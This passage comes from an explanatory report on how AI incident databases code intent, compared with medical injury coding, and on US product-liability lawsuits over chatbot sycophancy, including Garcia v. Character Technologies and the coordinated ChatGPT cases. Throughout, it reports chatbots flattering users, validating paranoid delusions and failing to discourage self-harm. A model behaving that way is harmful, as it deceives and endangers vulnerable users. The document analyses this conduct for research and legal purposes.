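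Even a perfect score on these ten incidents would also be weak evidence of how well coders handle joint-cause harms. The team took one incident from each of the repository's seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common: discrimination and toxicity, malicious actors, and failures of AI systems. Only one incident therefore came from human-computer interaction, which covers emotional dependence on a chatbot, while two came from malicious actors, where intent is usually obvious.

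For the EU AI Act ratings, the MIT team had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 scored highest overall and matched or exceeded the human baseline on every taxonomy. This shows that clearer instructions can help, but the model that benefited from the clarifications had also written them, and the team tested them on the same ten incidents that had prompted them. The team plans a larger study and intends to hold back some human-reviewed incidents to check the new instructions.

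The pilot also measured how often each model gave the same answer when it classified an incident three times. Opus 4.6 averaged 94 percent and Haiku 4.5 averaged 69 percent. A model with a low score adds random variation to the database, but a consistent model may still be making the same error each time.

### What other coding projects reveal

Most other projects offer even less evidence about agreement on intent. For the AI Risk Repository, one person extracted each risk and another coded it, which Slattery and colleagues acknowledge leaves room for errors and subjective bias. At an earlier stage, two people chose which documents to include and agreed on 21 of 23, but this does not show how well two people would agree about the causes of the risks in those documents.

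Slattery and colleagues also describe an error that a second coder might not have caught. Some writers probably meant to blame developers for biased systems but used phrases such as "the model generates". The rule was to follow the author's wording, so any coder who applied it carefully would enter "AI".

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, had two annotators independently classify every incident for its second taxonomy. Colleagues then reviewed the annotations, and CSET checked a random selection before publication, according to the AI Incident Database. This process is more careful than the repository's, but the taxonomy's page gives no agreement figure, either overall or on whether someone built or deployed the AI to do harm. The database has a separate page for "Annotator-1", which suggests that the data needed to calculate one exist.

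In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the differences between CSET's annotators but did not remove them. They attribute the remaining differences partly to the annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* later used more than 200 of the annotated incidents to identify six ways AI causes harm, which it classed as intentional or unintentional. It would help to know how many borderline incidents the annotators had disagreed about.

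*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, comes closer to capturing harms with joint causes because coders could assign several causes and several responsible entities to each incident. Two researchers independently coded reports from 2023 and 2024 and met weekly to resolve disagreements. They attributed 25 incidents to technical causes such as malfunctions, 10 to developers who built in problematic functions, and 69 to people who misused or misunderstood a system, with separate categories for organisations and governments.

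A coder using this scheme could record OpenAI's choices and ChatGPT's flattery together. But the researchers don't report how often they disagreed, only how they resolved their disagreements, and their list of causes doesn't include a separate judgement of intent. Discussion can improve the final code, but it also removes the evidence of how difficult the decision was unless someone keeps the original answers.

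High agreement about causes is possible when the question is narrow. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), five engineers classified 156 failures in services that run AI models, using a rulebook with four causes: infrastructure, model configuration, operations, and the inference engine (the software that runs the model). Two raters had tested a draft of the rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents and refined it. When the researchers had 31 incidents labelled again, kappa was 0.89, with a 95 percent interval from 0.75 to 1.00. But the engineers only had to decide which part of a system had failed, and they probably had better records than a newspaper could offer.

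No published study separately measures how often coders agree on intent when a harm comes from both design choices and unintended model behaviour. Agreement is probably lower than for frauds or software faults, because coders may also differ over which outcome to classify, but how much lower is unknown. Ten suitable incidents would be too few to find out. If two coders agreed on seven of them, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere between about 35 and 93 percent.

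### Intent in hospital and death records

Hospitals have coded intent for much longer than AI researchers have, and their codes are easier to check against other evidence. After a patient arrives with a gunshot wound, the hospital records whether it resulted from an assault, an accident, self-harm or a lawful act by the police. *Assessment of the Accuracy of Firearm Injury Intent Coding* (Miller, Azrael and colleagues, 2022) examined these codes for 1,227 patients treated at three major American trauma centres between 2008 and 2019. In their routine data, the hospitals had recorded 28 percent of the emergency visits for assaults as accidents.

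The facts needed to judge intent were often available. When Miller and colleagues classified the cases themselves, their answers nearly matched those of the hospitals' trauma registrars, who keep detailed records of serious injuries. The staff who coded the routine records reached different answers. The disagreement seems to come more from how those staff did the coding than from any difficulty in determining who meant to shoot whom.

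One likely reason is a default in the coding rules. *Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition on trauma hospitalization trends* explains that American guidelines tell coders to enter "unintentional" when the medical record does not specify intent. Coders may enter "undetermined" only if a doctor has written that the intent cannot be determined. If a doctor treats a gunshot wound and writes nothing about the shooting, coders therefore record it as an accident, although nobody has concluded that it was one.

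The same study looked at young adults in 12 states before and after hospitals adopted the newer version of the codes. The share of injuries coded as unintentional rose by 1.1 percent when the codes changed, while the share coded as undetermined fell by only 0.15 percent. Most of the rise matched a 1 percent fall in assaults. A rule meant for cases of unknown intent may therefore have led coders to record as unintentional some injuries they would previously have recorded as violence.

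Two coders who followed this default would agree on a record that doesn't state intent, but both could be wrong. Adding a third coder would not help, but better information might. *EMS injury cause codes more accurate than emergency department visit ICD-10-CM codes* (Snyder, Ising and Waller, 2024) reports a hand review of firearm injuries in North Carolina, which found that ambulance records gave the intent more accurately than emergency department codes. This may be because ambulance crews see the scene.

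AI incident databases have no written rule that unknown intent should be coded as "Unintentional". But the program that applied the Causal Taxonomy to incidents hardly ever used "Other", so it may have an unwritten default. Someone could test this by removing every clue about intent from a set of reports and counting how often the program still gives a definite answer.

Intent can be the weakest part of an otherwise useful death record. *Record-linkage comparison of verbal autopsy and routine civil registration death certification* compares official death registrations in a rural part of South Africa with verbal autopsies, in which interviewers ask people close to the dead person what happened. The registrations separated injuries from diseases fairly well, but they identified only 6 of the 35 deaths that the verbal autopsies classed as homicides and none of the 23 suicides. Verbal autopsies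 make mistakes too, and a family may hide a suicide, so these figures measure disagreement with a better source, not the true error rate. Coders of AI incidents may likewise find it much easier to recognise that a chatbot was involved than to say what anyone intended.

The American system for recording violent deaths takes more care. According to *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, a trained coder reads all the source documents on a death and assigns an intent, which at least one of the main sources must support. If the sources conflict, the coder follows the weight of the evidence. For example, if two sources report a suicide and a third lists the intent as undetermined, the coder enters suicide. "Undetermined" is one of the five categories, so coders do not have to record a death as an accident when evidence is missing.

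That system also settles some hard cases by rule. It counts a death from Russian roulette as suicide even without clear intent to die, because the risk was so high. In tort law, this would be recklessness. The rule probably helps coders agree, but a reader who took every recorded suicide as a deliberate attempt to die would misread the data. Coding a company's conscious disregard of danger as "intentional" would probably also help coders agree, but readers could wrongly conclude that the company meant to cause harm.

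### Agreement from shared reports

Coders of AI incidents usually read the same news stories, so they can repeat the same mistakes. In May 2025, most of the public evidence about the launch of HH came from OpenAI's own posts, and two coders who read them would probably both have entered "Unintentional". High agreement at that point would have reflected how little evidence was available. After The New York Times published its investigation in November, some coders might have coded the same launch differently.

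Adding coders corrects only the errors they make independently. If three coders each have a 20 percent chance of error and err independently, the majority will be wrong about 10 percent of the time. If misleading articles lead all three to make the same errors, the majority will be wrong 20 percent of the time, as often as a single coder. The same applies to language models, which may also share habits of interpretation because they learned from much of the same text. In the MIT pilot, the ban on outside knowledge made the comparison between people and models fair, but it also prevented reviewers from correcting reports they knew were mistaken.

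The way a reporter tells the story can also affect a model's answer. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the tracker's program first reads the reports, summarises the incident and assigns the causal codes. It then rates severity in a separate step that uses only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings. Even so, spot checks suggested that about 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The program still reads the commentary when it assigns the causal codes, so a headline that blames "the chatbot" may influence the entity code.

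News coverage affects which incidents coders see. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that databases built from news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events and too few slow or widespread harms. Dependence that develops over months is easy to miss until it ends in a death. When they searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, they found 12 matching entries for 2025. Six concerned individuals, three were safety tests, and three were composite accounts that could each cover many people. Two coders could agree on all 12 entries while recording almost nothing about how intent varied among the people the composite accounts cover.

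These problems affect totals more than trends, provided the error rate stays the same. In the MIT timeline, the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, but according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study of the tracker. Suppose coders mislabelled 28 percent of intentional incidents, the same rate as for assaults in the hospital data, and never made the opposite mistake. A true rise from 30 to 50 percent would then appear as a smaller rise, from 21.6 to 36 percent. The error rate will change, however, if joint-cause harms from chatbots become more common and coders find them harder to classify than deepfake frauds.

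Some facts about an incident may stay unknown however many people code it. Paeth and colleagues point out that an AI system caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it, which can be impossible to establish. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* acknowledges that causes known only inside companies are missing or rare in its data, because developers seldom disclose them. Miller and colleagues could find the hospitals' mistakes because they had fuller records to compare with the codes. For AI incidents, the nearest equivalent is the internal messages and test results that companies must hand over in lawsuits. Researchers could code a set of cases from news reports, code them again after those documents become public, and count how many intent codes change.

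## Design defect: liability that does not ask about intent

Internal documents from lawsuits could change how coders judge a company's intent, but the plaintiffs in many of those lawsuits do not need to prove intent. They claim that the chatbot was a defective product and sue under strict liability, which does not depend on how careful the company was. They still have to show what was wrong with the product, which is harder when the defect is a tendency nobody specified than when it is a crack in a bottle.

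### Three kinds of defect

The Restatement's volume on product liability (1998) distinguishes three kinds of defect, and most American courts do the same:

- A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack.
- A product has a design defect if the plan itself is unsafe, so that every unit has the flaw. An example is a car whose fuel tank sits where an ordinary rear collision will rupture it.
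- A maker fails to warn if it leaves out a warning or instruction that would have reduced a foreseeable danger, such as a note on a medicine's label about alcohol.

Jurors in a manufacturing case compare the product with its maker's own plan, but in a design case they must judge the plan itself, so they need another standard. Claims about warnings depend more on knowledge than the phrase "strict liability" suggests. In Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas (1991), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court limited such claims to risks that the maker knew about or that the best science of the time could have revealed.

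### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh the dangers of the design against its benefits. They consider how likely and how serious the injuries are, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for consumers.

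California lets a plaintiff win under either test because of its Supreme Court's decision in Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground at a building site when its load of timber began to shift. He scrambled off, and falling timber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising outriggers, among other safety features. The trial judge told the jury that a defective design had to be "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and the jury found for the manufacturer. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict.

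The court also shifted the burden of proof to the manufacturer once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that manufacturers hold most of the technical evidence. Chatbot developers also hold most of the technical evidence about their products.

The Restatement makes a design defect harder for plaintiffs to prove, because it requires them to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. Florida's Supreme Court refused to adopt that requirement in Aubin v. Union Carbide (2015) and kept the consumer expectations test.

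| Test | What makes the design defective | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations (California, Florida) | The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect | The plaintiff |
| Risk-utility under Barker (California) | The design's risks outweigh its benefits | The company, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury |
| Reasonable alternative design (Restatement) | A reasonable alternative would have reduced foreseeable risks, and the product was not reasonably safe without it | The plaintiff |

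It is hard to say what an ordinary consumer expects of a chatbot. In Soule v. General Motors (1994), California's Supreme Court restricted the consumer expectations test to cases where jurors can tell from everyday experience that a product failed. People know that a car should not explode while idling at a traffic light, but not how its frame should bend in a particular collision. In a federal suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, the complaint states that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to validate a user's paranoid delusions, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Jurors could probably decide that without an expert, but they would find it much harder to say how warm a chatbot should be over six months of conversation.

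Under this test, unlike the risk-utility test, a fault can also count for less as it becomes better known. As more people learn that chatbots flatter, fewer can say that flattery surprised them, so a company's product could become less defective in law even if it is no safer.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a company sells a chatbot whose training rewards longer conversations, and could have sold the same chatbot without that reward. The figures below are hypothetical and cover one million users for one year.

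| | With the engagement reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the chatbot's help to users | $400 million | $385 million |
| Serious injuries among users | 12 | 3 |
| Cost of those injuries, at $5 million each | $60 million | $15 million |
| Extra cost of training and testing | $0 | $5 million |
| Value left after the costs | $340 million | $365 million |

Plaintiffs in design cases usually attack one feature, so the useful comparison is between the chatbot trained with the engagement reward and the one trained without it. Removing the reward prevents nine injuries, which would have caused $45 million of harm, and costs $20 million in lost help and extra work. On these numbers the design is defective. It would easily pass if jurors compared it with having no chatbot, because its $400 million of benefit far exceeds its $60 million of harm.

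The result depends on how many injuries the change would prevent. The two designs break even at four injuries, since 4 × $5 million = $20 million. If the sycophancy came mostly from the model's initial training text, as some of the research on training stages suggests, removing the reward might prevent only two or three injuries, and the original design would be better.

The burden of proof matters if the experts disagree and the jurors cannot tell whether the true number is above or below four. The plaintiff would lose under the Restatement, which requires the plaintiff to prove that the alternative was better, but the company would lose under Barker. A developer that never ran the comparison would therefore be in a weak position in California, although its ignorance might help it in a state that follows the Restatement.

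Jurors do not fill in a table like this one, and many would refuse to put a price on a death. Jurors would also have to decide what counts as a benefit. The company might argue that longer conversations show people value the product, but the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested also made conversations longer.

A plaintiff suing over HH would have an unusually good alternative design to cite, because OpenAI already had the previous version, GG, and went back to it within days. The company could answer that versions before GG were worse at maths, science and coding. That is a proper argument under the risk-utility test, but it supports keeping GG more than it supports launching HH. A plaintiff who used GPT-4o for months would need a different alternative, because their complaint would also cover GG.

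### Where an emergent tendency fits

Lawyers could describe sycophancy as a design defect, a manufacturing defect or a danger that calls for a warning, and the choice affects what a plaintiff has to prove.

The argument for calling the tendency a design defect is that every copy of the model has it. A company trains one set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and runs them for everyone. It also chooses the reward signals, and OpenAI reportedly chose HH from several finished versions after testing them. A company that tests a version and then releases it has arguably adopted that version's behaviour as its design.

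Design defects are nearly always unwanted results of a plan. Nobody plans for a fuel tank to rupture, and the flattery can likewise be a design defect even though nobody planned it. A more serious difficulty is identifying the part of the design to blame. A plaintiff can't point to a tendency as they could to a fuel tank, because it is spread across billions of weights, and OpenAI thought that several changes in combination may have produced it. The plaintiff would have to point to something that people chose, such as the rating signal, the memory feature or the decision to release.

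The argument that HH had a manufacturing defect starts with OpenAI's own Model Spec, which said its models should not be sycophantic. HH was sycophantic. The Barker court described a manufacturing defect as one where the product "differs from the manufacturer's intended result" or from other units of the same line, and HH fits the first half of that description quite well. It does not matter that every copy had the same fault. If a factory uses the wrong steel for a whole batch of ladders, every ladder in the batch has a manufacturing defect, because the plan called for different steel. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) covers both manufacturing and design defects as possible claims against chatbot companies.

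Manufacturing defect would be the best category for plaintiffs, since the company could not defend itself by showing that the model's benefits outweighed its risks. But the Model Spec states aims, not a design that engineers can build from directly. A ladder factory has already made ladders that match its drawing, while no developer has made a model that meets its specification in every conversation. Treating each departure as a manufacturing defect would make companies liable for almost any bad answer. It would also reward developers that publish vague specifications or none. The category seems better suited to production errors, such as a server that loads the wrong version of a model.

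All copies of a chatbot produce terrible replies at some rate, and that rate is a property of the design. Comparing one such reply to the single cracked bottle in a good batch is therefore misleading, even though the chatbot's randomness can make the two look alike.

One argument for a warning is that developers know about sycophancy and cannot yet remove it completely. A warning is easy to add and lets people decide how far to trust the chatbot's praise. It might work for someone who wants feedback on a business plan, but it would probably do little for someone with a delusion, particularly if the chatbot keeps agreeing with the delusion after the warning appears. Under the Restatement's commentary, a warning does not generally replace a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted.

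Sycophancy strengthened by a company's training choices fits design defect best. Plaintiffs do not have to pick one category, though, and those suing OpenAI generally claim both a defective design and a failure to warn.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on these questions is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who had used Character.AI since April 2023. The defendants, who were the app's maker, its two founders, Google, and Google's parent company, asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before any evidence came in. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the May 2025 order decided what Garcia could try to prove and made no finding about what the companies had done.

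The defendants argued that product liability did not apply because Character.AI was a service. Florida follows an older section of the Restatement that gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, including in cases about violent video games and Dungeons & Dragons. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product after a Lyft driver hit someone, because the plaintiff claimed that the app distracted the driver.

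Conway found that some of Garcia's complaints concerned content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others concerned the app's design: it did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters programmed with human mannerisms. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore treated the app as a product where a claim arose from defects in the app, but not where it arose from ideas or expressions within it.

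Sycophancy is close to the line between design and expression because it appears only in words, whereas a missing age check doesn't depend on what an app's characters say. The nearest comparison is Garcia's complaint about human mannerisms. Stuttering and "uhm" are also words on a screen, and Conway counted them as design. On that reasoning, a plaintiff could argue that the reward signal is a design choice, even if each flattering sentence is expression. But the order describes mannerisms that someone programmed, and Conway did not have to consider a habit that emerged from training. Her reasoning is also rather broad, since almost any harmful conversation depends on some design choice.

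#### Google as a supplier

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Under Florida law, a component supplier can be liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in building it into the product and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Conway said that it would not be enough if Character.AI had only used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia's allegations were enough, if true. She alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have run without Google's specialised computing.

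Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge that someone else is doing wrong. Google argued that nobody could aid and abet a strict liability violation, because strict liability requires no knowledge of a defect. Conway disagreed, since a company can know that a product is defective even when the maker's liability does not depend on knowing. According to the complaint, Google's researchers had studied the dangers of an earlier model, and Google had refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. Garcia therefore needed the alleged facts about Google's knowledge for the aiding and abetting claim, but not for the strict liability claim against Google.

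#### Why the emotional distress claim failed

Conway dismissed only one claim outright, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and she did so without deciding what anyone at Character.AI intended. In Florida this claim requires extreme and outrageous conduct, committed either intentionally or recklessly. Conway held that the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough, partly because it involved no physical contact. She added that it was directed at Sewell and not at his mother, who was not present. A coder should therefore not treat the dismissal as evidence for "Unintentional".

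Conway refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the parties settled in January 2026, before the court reached the merits. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the line between design and expression. Other judges can follow the order if they find it persuasive, but it does not bind them. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that early wins of this kind may offer plaintiffs "false hope".

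### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

The largest group of cases is in California, where Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered on 3 February that twelve lawsuits against OpenAI go forward together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported this, while Adam Raine's parents and the bank representing a murdered woman's estate opposed it. Murphy's order halted arguments over whether the complaints were legally sufficient until a new judge took over, so it did not address whether ChatGPT is defective.

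The petition that began the process covered eight of the cases, all concerning GPT-4o and deaths or other harms in or after April 2025. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI designed the product to foster psychological dependency, and they attribute the harm to "deliberate design choices". They blame memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, persistent attempts to prolong conversations, and constant availability. Nobody in the eight summaries claims a manufacturing defect. Such a claim would treat the flattery as a departure from OpenAI's plan, which would weaken the argument that OpenAI planned it.

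Their list treats sycophancy as a feature like memory. OpenAI's engineers built memory on purpose, but the company says the sycophancy was a mistake. The plaintiffs don't need to prove otherwise for a strict liability claim, since a jury could find that the design made GPT-4o dangerously sycophantic without deciding whether anyone intended that.

The federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. According to the complaints, he had spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o, which reinforced his belief that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him. Adams's estate sued in state court, and Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. On 13 April 2026, the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the federal case while the state courts dealt with the first.

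Hagens Berman, the law firm that represents Soelberg's estate, accurately lists this ruling on its website as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", but the motion was about which court should go first. Seeborg did not rule that the estate had a good claim. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he wrote that a design that encourages violence towards others in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with one that encourages self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's. He also noted that a failure to warn depends on which specific risks the company knew about. The same conversations could therefore support one estate's claim and not the other's.

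*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. With Florida's suit from June, courts in nine states now have similar claims before them. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that the company worked to increase engagement and build dependency. Four more people sued in San Francisco the same day, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the coordinated proceeding. Because a case about safety claims depends on what OpenAI told the public, the states could win without a ruling that ChatGPT's design is defective.

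### The companies' defences

OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If courts agree that it is a service rather than a product, strict liability generally will not apply, although negligence still can. OpenAI's position has some support in a 2023 California decision that Facebook was more like a service than a product, though the court did not consider the recommendation algorithm separately. That year, a federal judge in California allowed product claims about particular features of social media platforms. A state judge also allowed a claim that Uber's app is a product to proceed, in McLaughlin's *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), but only because she had to accept the allegation as true at that stage.

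In a case about a man's suicide and its Gemini chatbot, Google argues that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Although every conversation is different, researchers can measure a tendency across many of them, as De Freitas and colleagues did for companion apps. A plaintiff can therefore describe the defect as the model's rate of harmful replies, rather than a fault in any one conversation.

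**Protected speech.** The First Amendment limits the American government's power to restrict speech, including through damages awarded by courts. In Garcia, the defendants said that users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She thought the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together express anything. The case settled before the question was resolved.

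Plaintiffs reply that they object to the design, not the message. This argument has worked against social media companies. After the K.G.M. verdict against Meta, the trial court wrote that the Supreme Court's leading decision on platforms' speech rights had not addressed harm from design features, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. The argument is more convincing for an age check or a usage timer than for sycophancy, because an order to make a chatbot less agreeable is partly an order about what it says.

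A related defence is Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content other people provide. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* points out that Conway did not address it. The defence seems a poor fit for a chatbot's replies, since the company's own model writes them.

**Misuse.** A maker has to consider the uses of its product that it can reasonably foresee, including careless ones, but it does not have to protect people against every strange use. People stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses under someone changing a light bulb may be defective. OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, but a company can foresee a use that its terms of service forbid. By October 2025 OpenAI was publishing estimates of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning, so after that date it could hardly call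 such conversations unforeseeable.

Courts usually ask whether a company could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the particular injury. In Florida, someone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" has a duty of care if they can control that risk. Conway found that Garcia's allegations met this standard. Foreseeability is harder for plaintiffs to show when a user commits a crime against someone else. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is stronger if the user hid his plans than if he discussed them with the chatbot at length.

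To prove causation in a joint-cause case, the plaintiff has to show that the design choice produced or strengthened the tendency at issue, that the tendency affected what the chatbot told this user, and that those replies helped cause the injury. Any of these steps can fail. For example, the model might have flattered users even without the engagement reward, the harmful reply might have been a factual answer rather than flattery, or the user might have come to harm anyway. Arnold & Porter, which writes from the defence side, lists causation, injury and feasible alternative design among the traditional limits on these claims.

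Statistics can show that a design is bad without showing that it injured a particular person. Suppose that removing the invented chatbot's engagement reward would instead reduce injuries from twelve to seven. The alternative design is still better, because preventing five injuries is worth $25 million and costs $20 million. But the chance that the reward caused any one victim's injury is only 5 in 12, or 42 percent, compared with 9 in 12, or 75 percent, under the original numbers. Civil plaintiffs normally have to show that their account is more likely than not, so on these figures alone all twelve could lose, although the reward injured five of them.

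Transcripts can help an individual plaintiff where statistics can't. If they show that a user's beliefs repeatedly became more extreme soon after the chatbot endorsed them, that is better evidence in that user's case than an average across users. Transcripts still do not show how the user would have fared with a less sycophantic chatbot. However, plaintiffs do not have to show that the chatbot was the only cause, and the law has ways to divide responsibility among several causes.

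### Dividing the fault

Most American states use comparative fault, under which a jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault. California and Florida apply it to strict liability as well as negligence. The claim may fail if the product was used in a way so unusual that the maker could not have foreseen it, but careless use that was foreseeable normally only reduces the award.

Suppose a companion app injures an adult user. The jury sets the damages at $10 million and assigns 60 percent of the fault to the app's maker, 15 percent to the company that supplied the model, and 25 percent to the user. In Florida, the maker pays $6 million and the supplier pays $1.5 million. If the maker is bankrupt, the user does not recover the maker's share from the supplier. Since 2023, a Florida plaintiff who bears more than half of the fault generally recovers nothing.

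In California, the user also loses 25 percent, leaving $7.5 million. But California courts generally treat companies that supplied the same defective product as a single unit, so the user could collect the whole amount from either company, and the two would then settle their shares between themselves. Whether a model supplier counts as part of the chain that produced the product therefore matters much more in California, because a start-up may have little money while the company whose model it uses may be one of the richest in the world.

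Deciding the user's share of the fault is likely to be the most painful part of such a trial. Juries judge children by what is reasonable for their age, and a defendant who blames a dead teenager risks angering the jury. If the user was an adult with delusions, the plaintiff can argue that the product damaged the judgement that the company says he should have used. Adams's estate has a simpler case in this respect because she was not the user and did nothing to bring about her death. OpenAI can still try to place most of the fault on her son.

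A jury can therefore recognise several causes where the Causal Taxonomy allows only one, but it can divide fault only among people and organisations. A model cannot be a defendant, so the jury assigns it no percentage of the fault, and a company cannot reduce its own share by blaming a tendency that emerged in training. If that tendency made the product defective, the companies that built and sold it are at fault.

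## Knowledge, conscious disregard and punitive damages

A company that sells a defective product owes compensation whatever its managers knew or wanted. Many plaintiffs also ask for punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant and deter others. To win them, a plaintiff has to prove something about the defendant's state of mind, so intent matters even in a strict liability or negligence case.

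### What California requires

Many of the American lawsuits over social media and chatbots are in California, where *Civil Code section 3294* governs punitive damages. The plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, which means showing that the claim is highly probable, not just more likely than not.

The statute defines malice as either an intent to injure the plaintiff or "despicable conduct" by someone who wilfully and consciously disregards other people's rights or safety. Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 3948. Punitive Damages* (2023), defendants show this disregard when they are aware of the probable dangerous consequences of their conduct and deliberately fail to avoid them. This second form of malice is closest to recklessness among the grades of intent, because the danger has to be probable, not practically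 certain, and the defendant need not wish to hurt anyone.

Oppression means despicable conduct that puts someone through cruel and unjust hardship in conscious disregard of their rights. Fraud means misrepresenting or concealing an important fact to cause injury or deprive someone of property or rights. Carelessness alone does not meet any of these definitions.

Punitive damages for conscious disregard also require the conduct to be despicable, which the instruction defines as so "vile, base, or contemptible" that reasonable people would despise it. A jury could therefore believe that a company knew about a danger and ignored it, yet refuse to award punitive damages. A coder should not treat that refusal as a finding that the company knew nothing.

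When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must also connect the misconduct to an officer, a director or a "managing agent", meaning an employee whose decisions ultimately determine company policy. That person must have committed, authorised or later approved the misconduct, or knowingly employed someone unfit. Neither a job title nor a large staff settles whether an employee is a managing agent. These requirements make it hard to justify punitive damages by combining what junior employees knew. The Model Behavior team's doubts about HH, for instance, would support punitive damages only if someone with real authority over policy shared them or heard about them.

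### The K.G.M. trial

The first jury to apply these rules to the design of social media platforms sat in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as K.G.M., or Kaley, had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. Her case was a bellwether, a test case that helps the parties in thousands of similar lawsuits judge what their claims are worth. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

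According to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026), Kaley's lawyers argued that autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and algorithmic recommendations kept young users engaged in a way that resembled addiction. They focused on these features rather than other people's posts, partly to avoid a Section 230 defence. Kaley testified that cyberbullying on the apps made her feel bad but that staying away from them made her feel worse.

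The case only partly resembles a joint-cause harm. Infinite scroll and autoplay work as engineers designed them to. Recommendations are more like a chatbot's replies, because engineers choose what the system optimises and the system learns what to show each user. The jury did not have to say which feature caused the harm, so the verdict is weaker evidence about learned behaviour than about features that engineers specified.

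Internal documents were central to the plaintiff's case. One set out what YouTube called a "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. This is good evidence that YouTube wanted engagement, but a company can want more viewing without knowing that it harms children. To prove malice, the plaintiff's lawyers also needed evidence that the companies knew of the danger. Chakraborty reports in *Jury Verdict* that the lawyers presented the companies' own research on the risks.

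Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that Meta does not design its platforms to maximise the time people spend on them, and disputed internal documents that suggested otherwise. Two jurors later told reporters that his testimony "didn't sit well with us" and that he had seemed to change parts of it. California jurors may infer malice from indirect evidence, so an executive's credibility can matter as much as a document.

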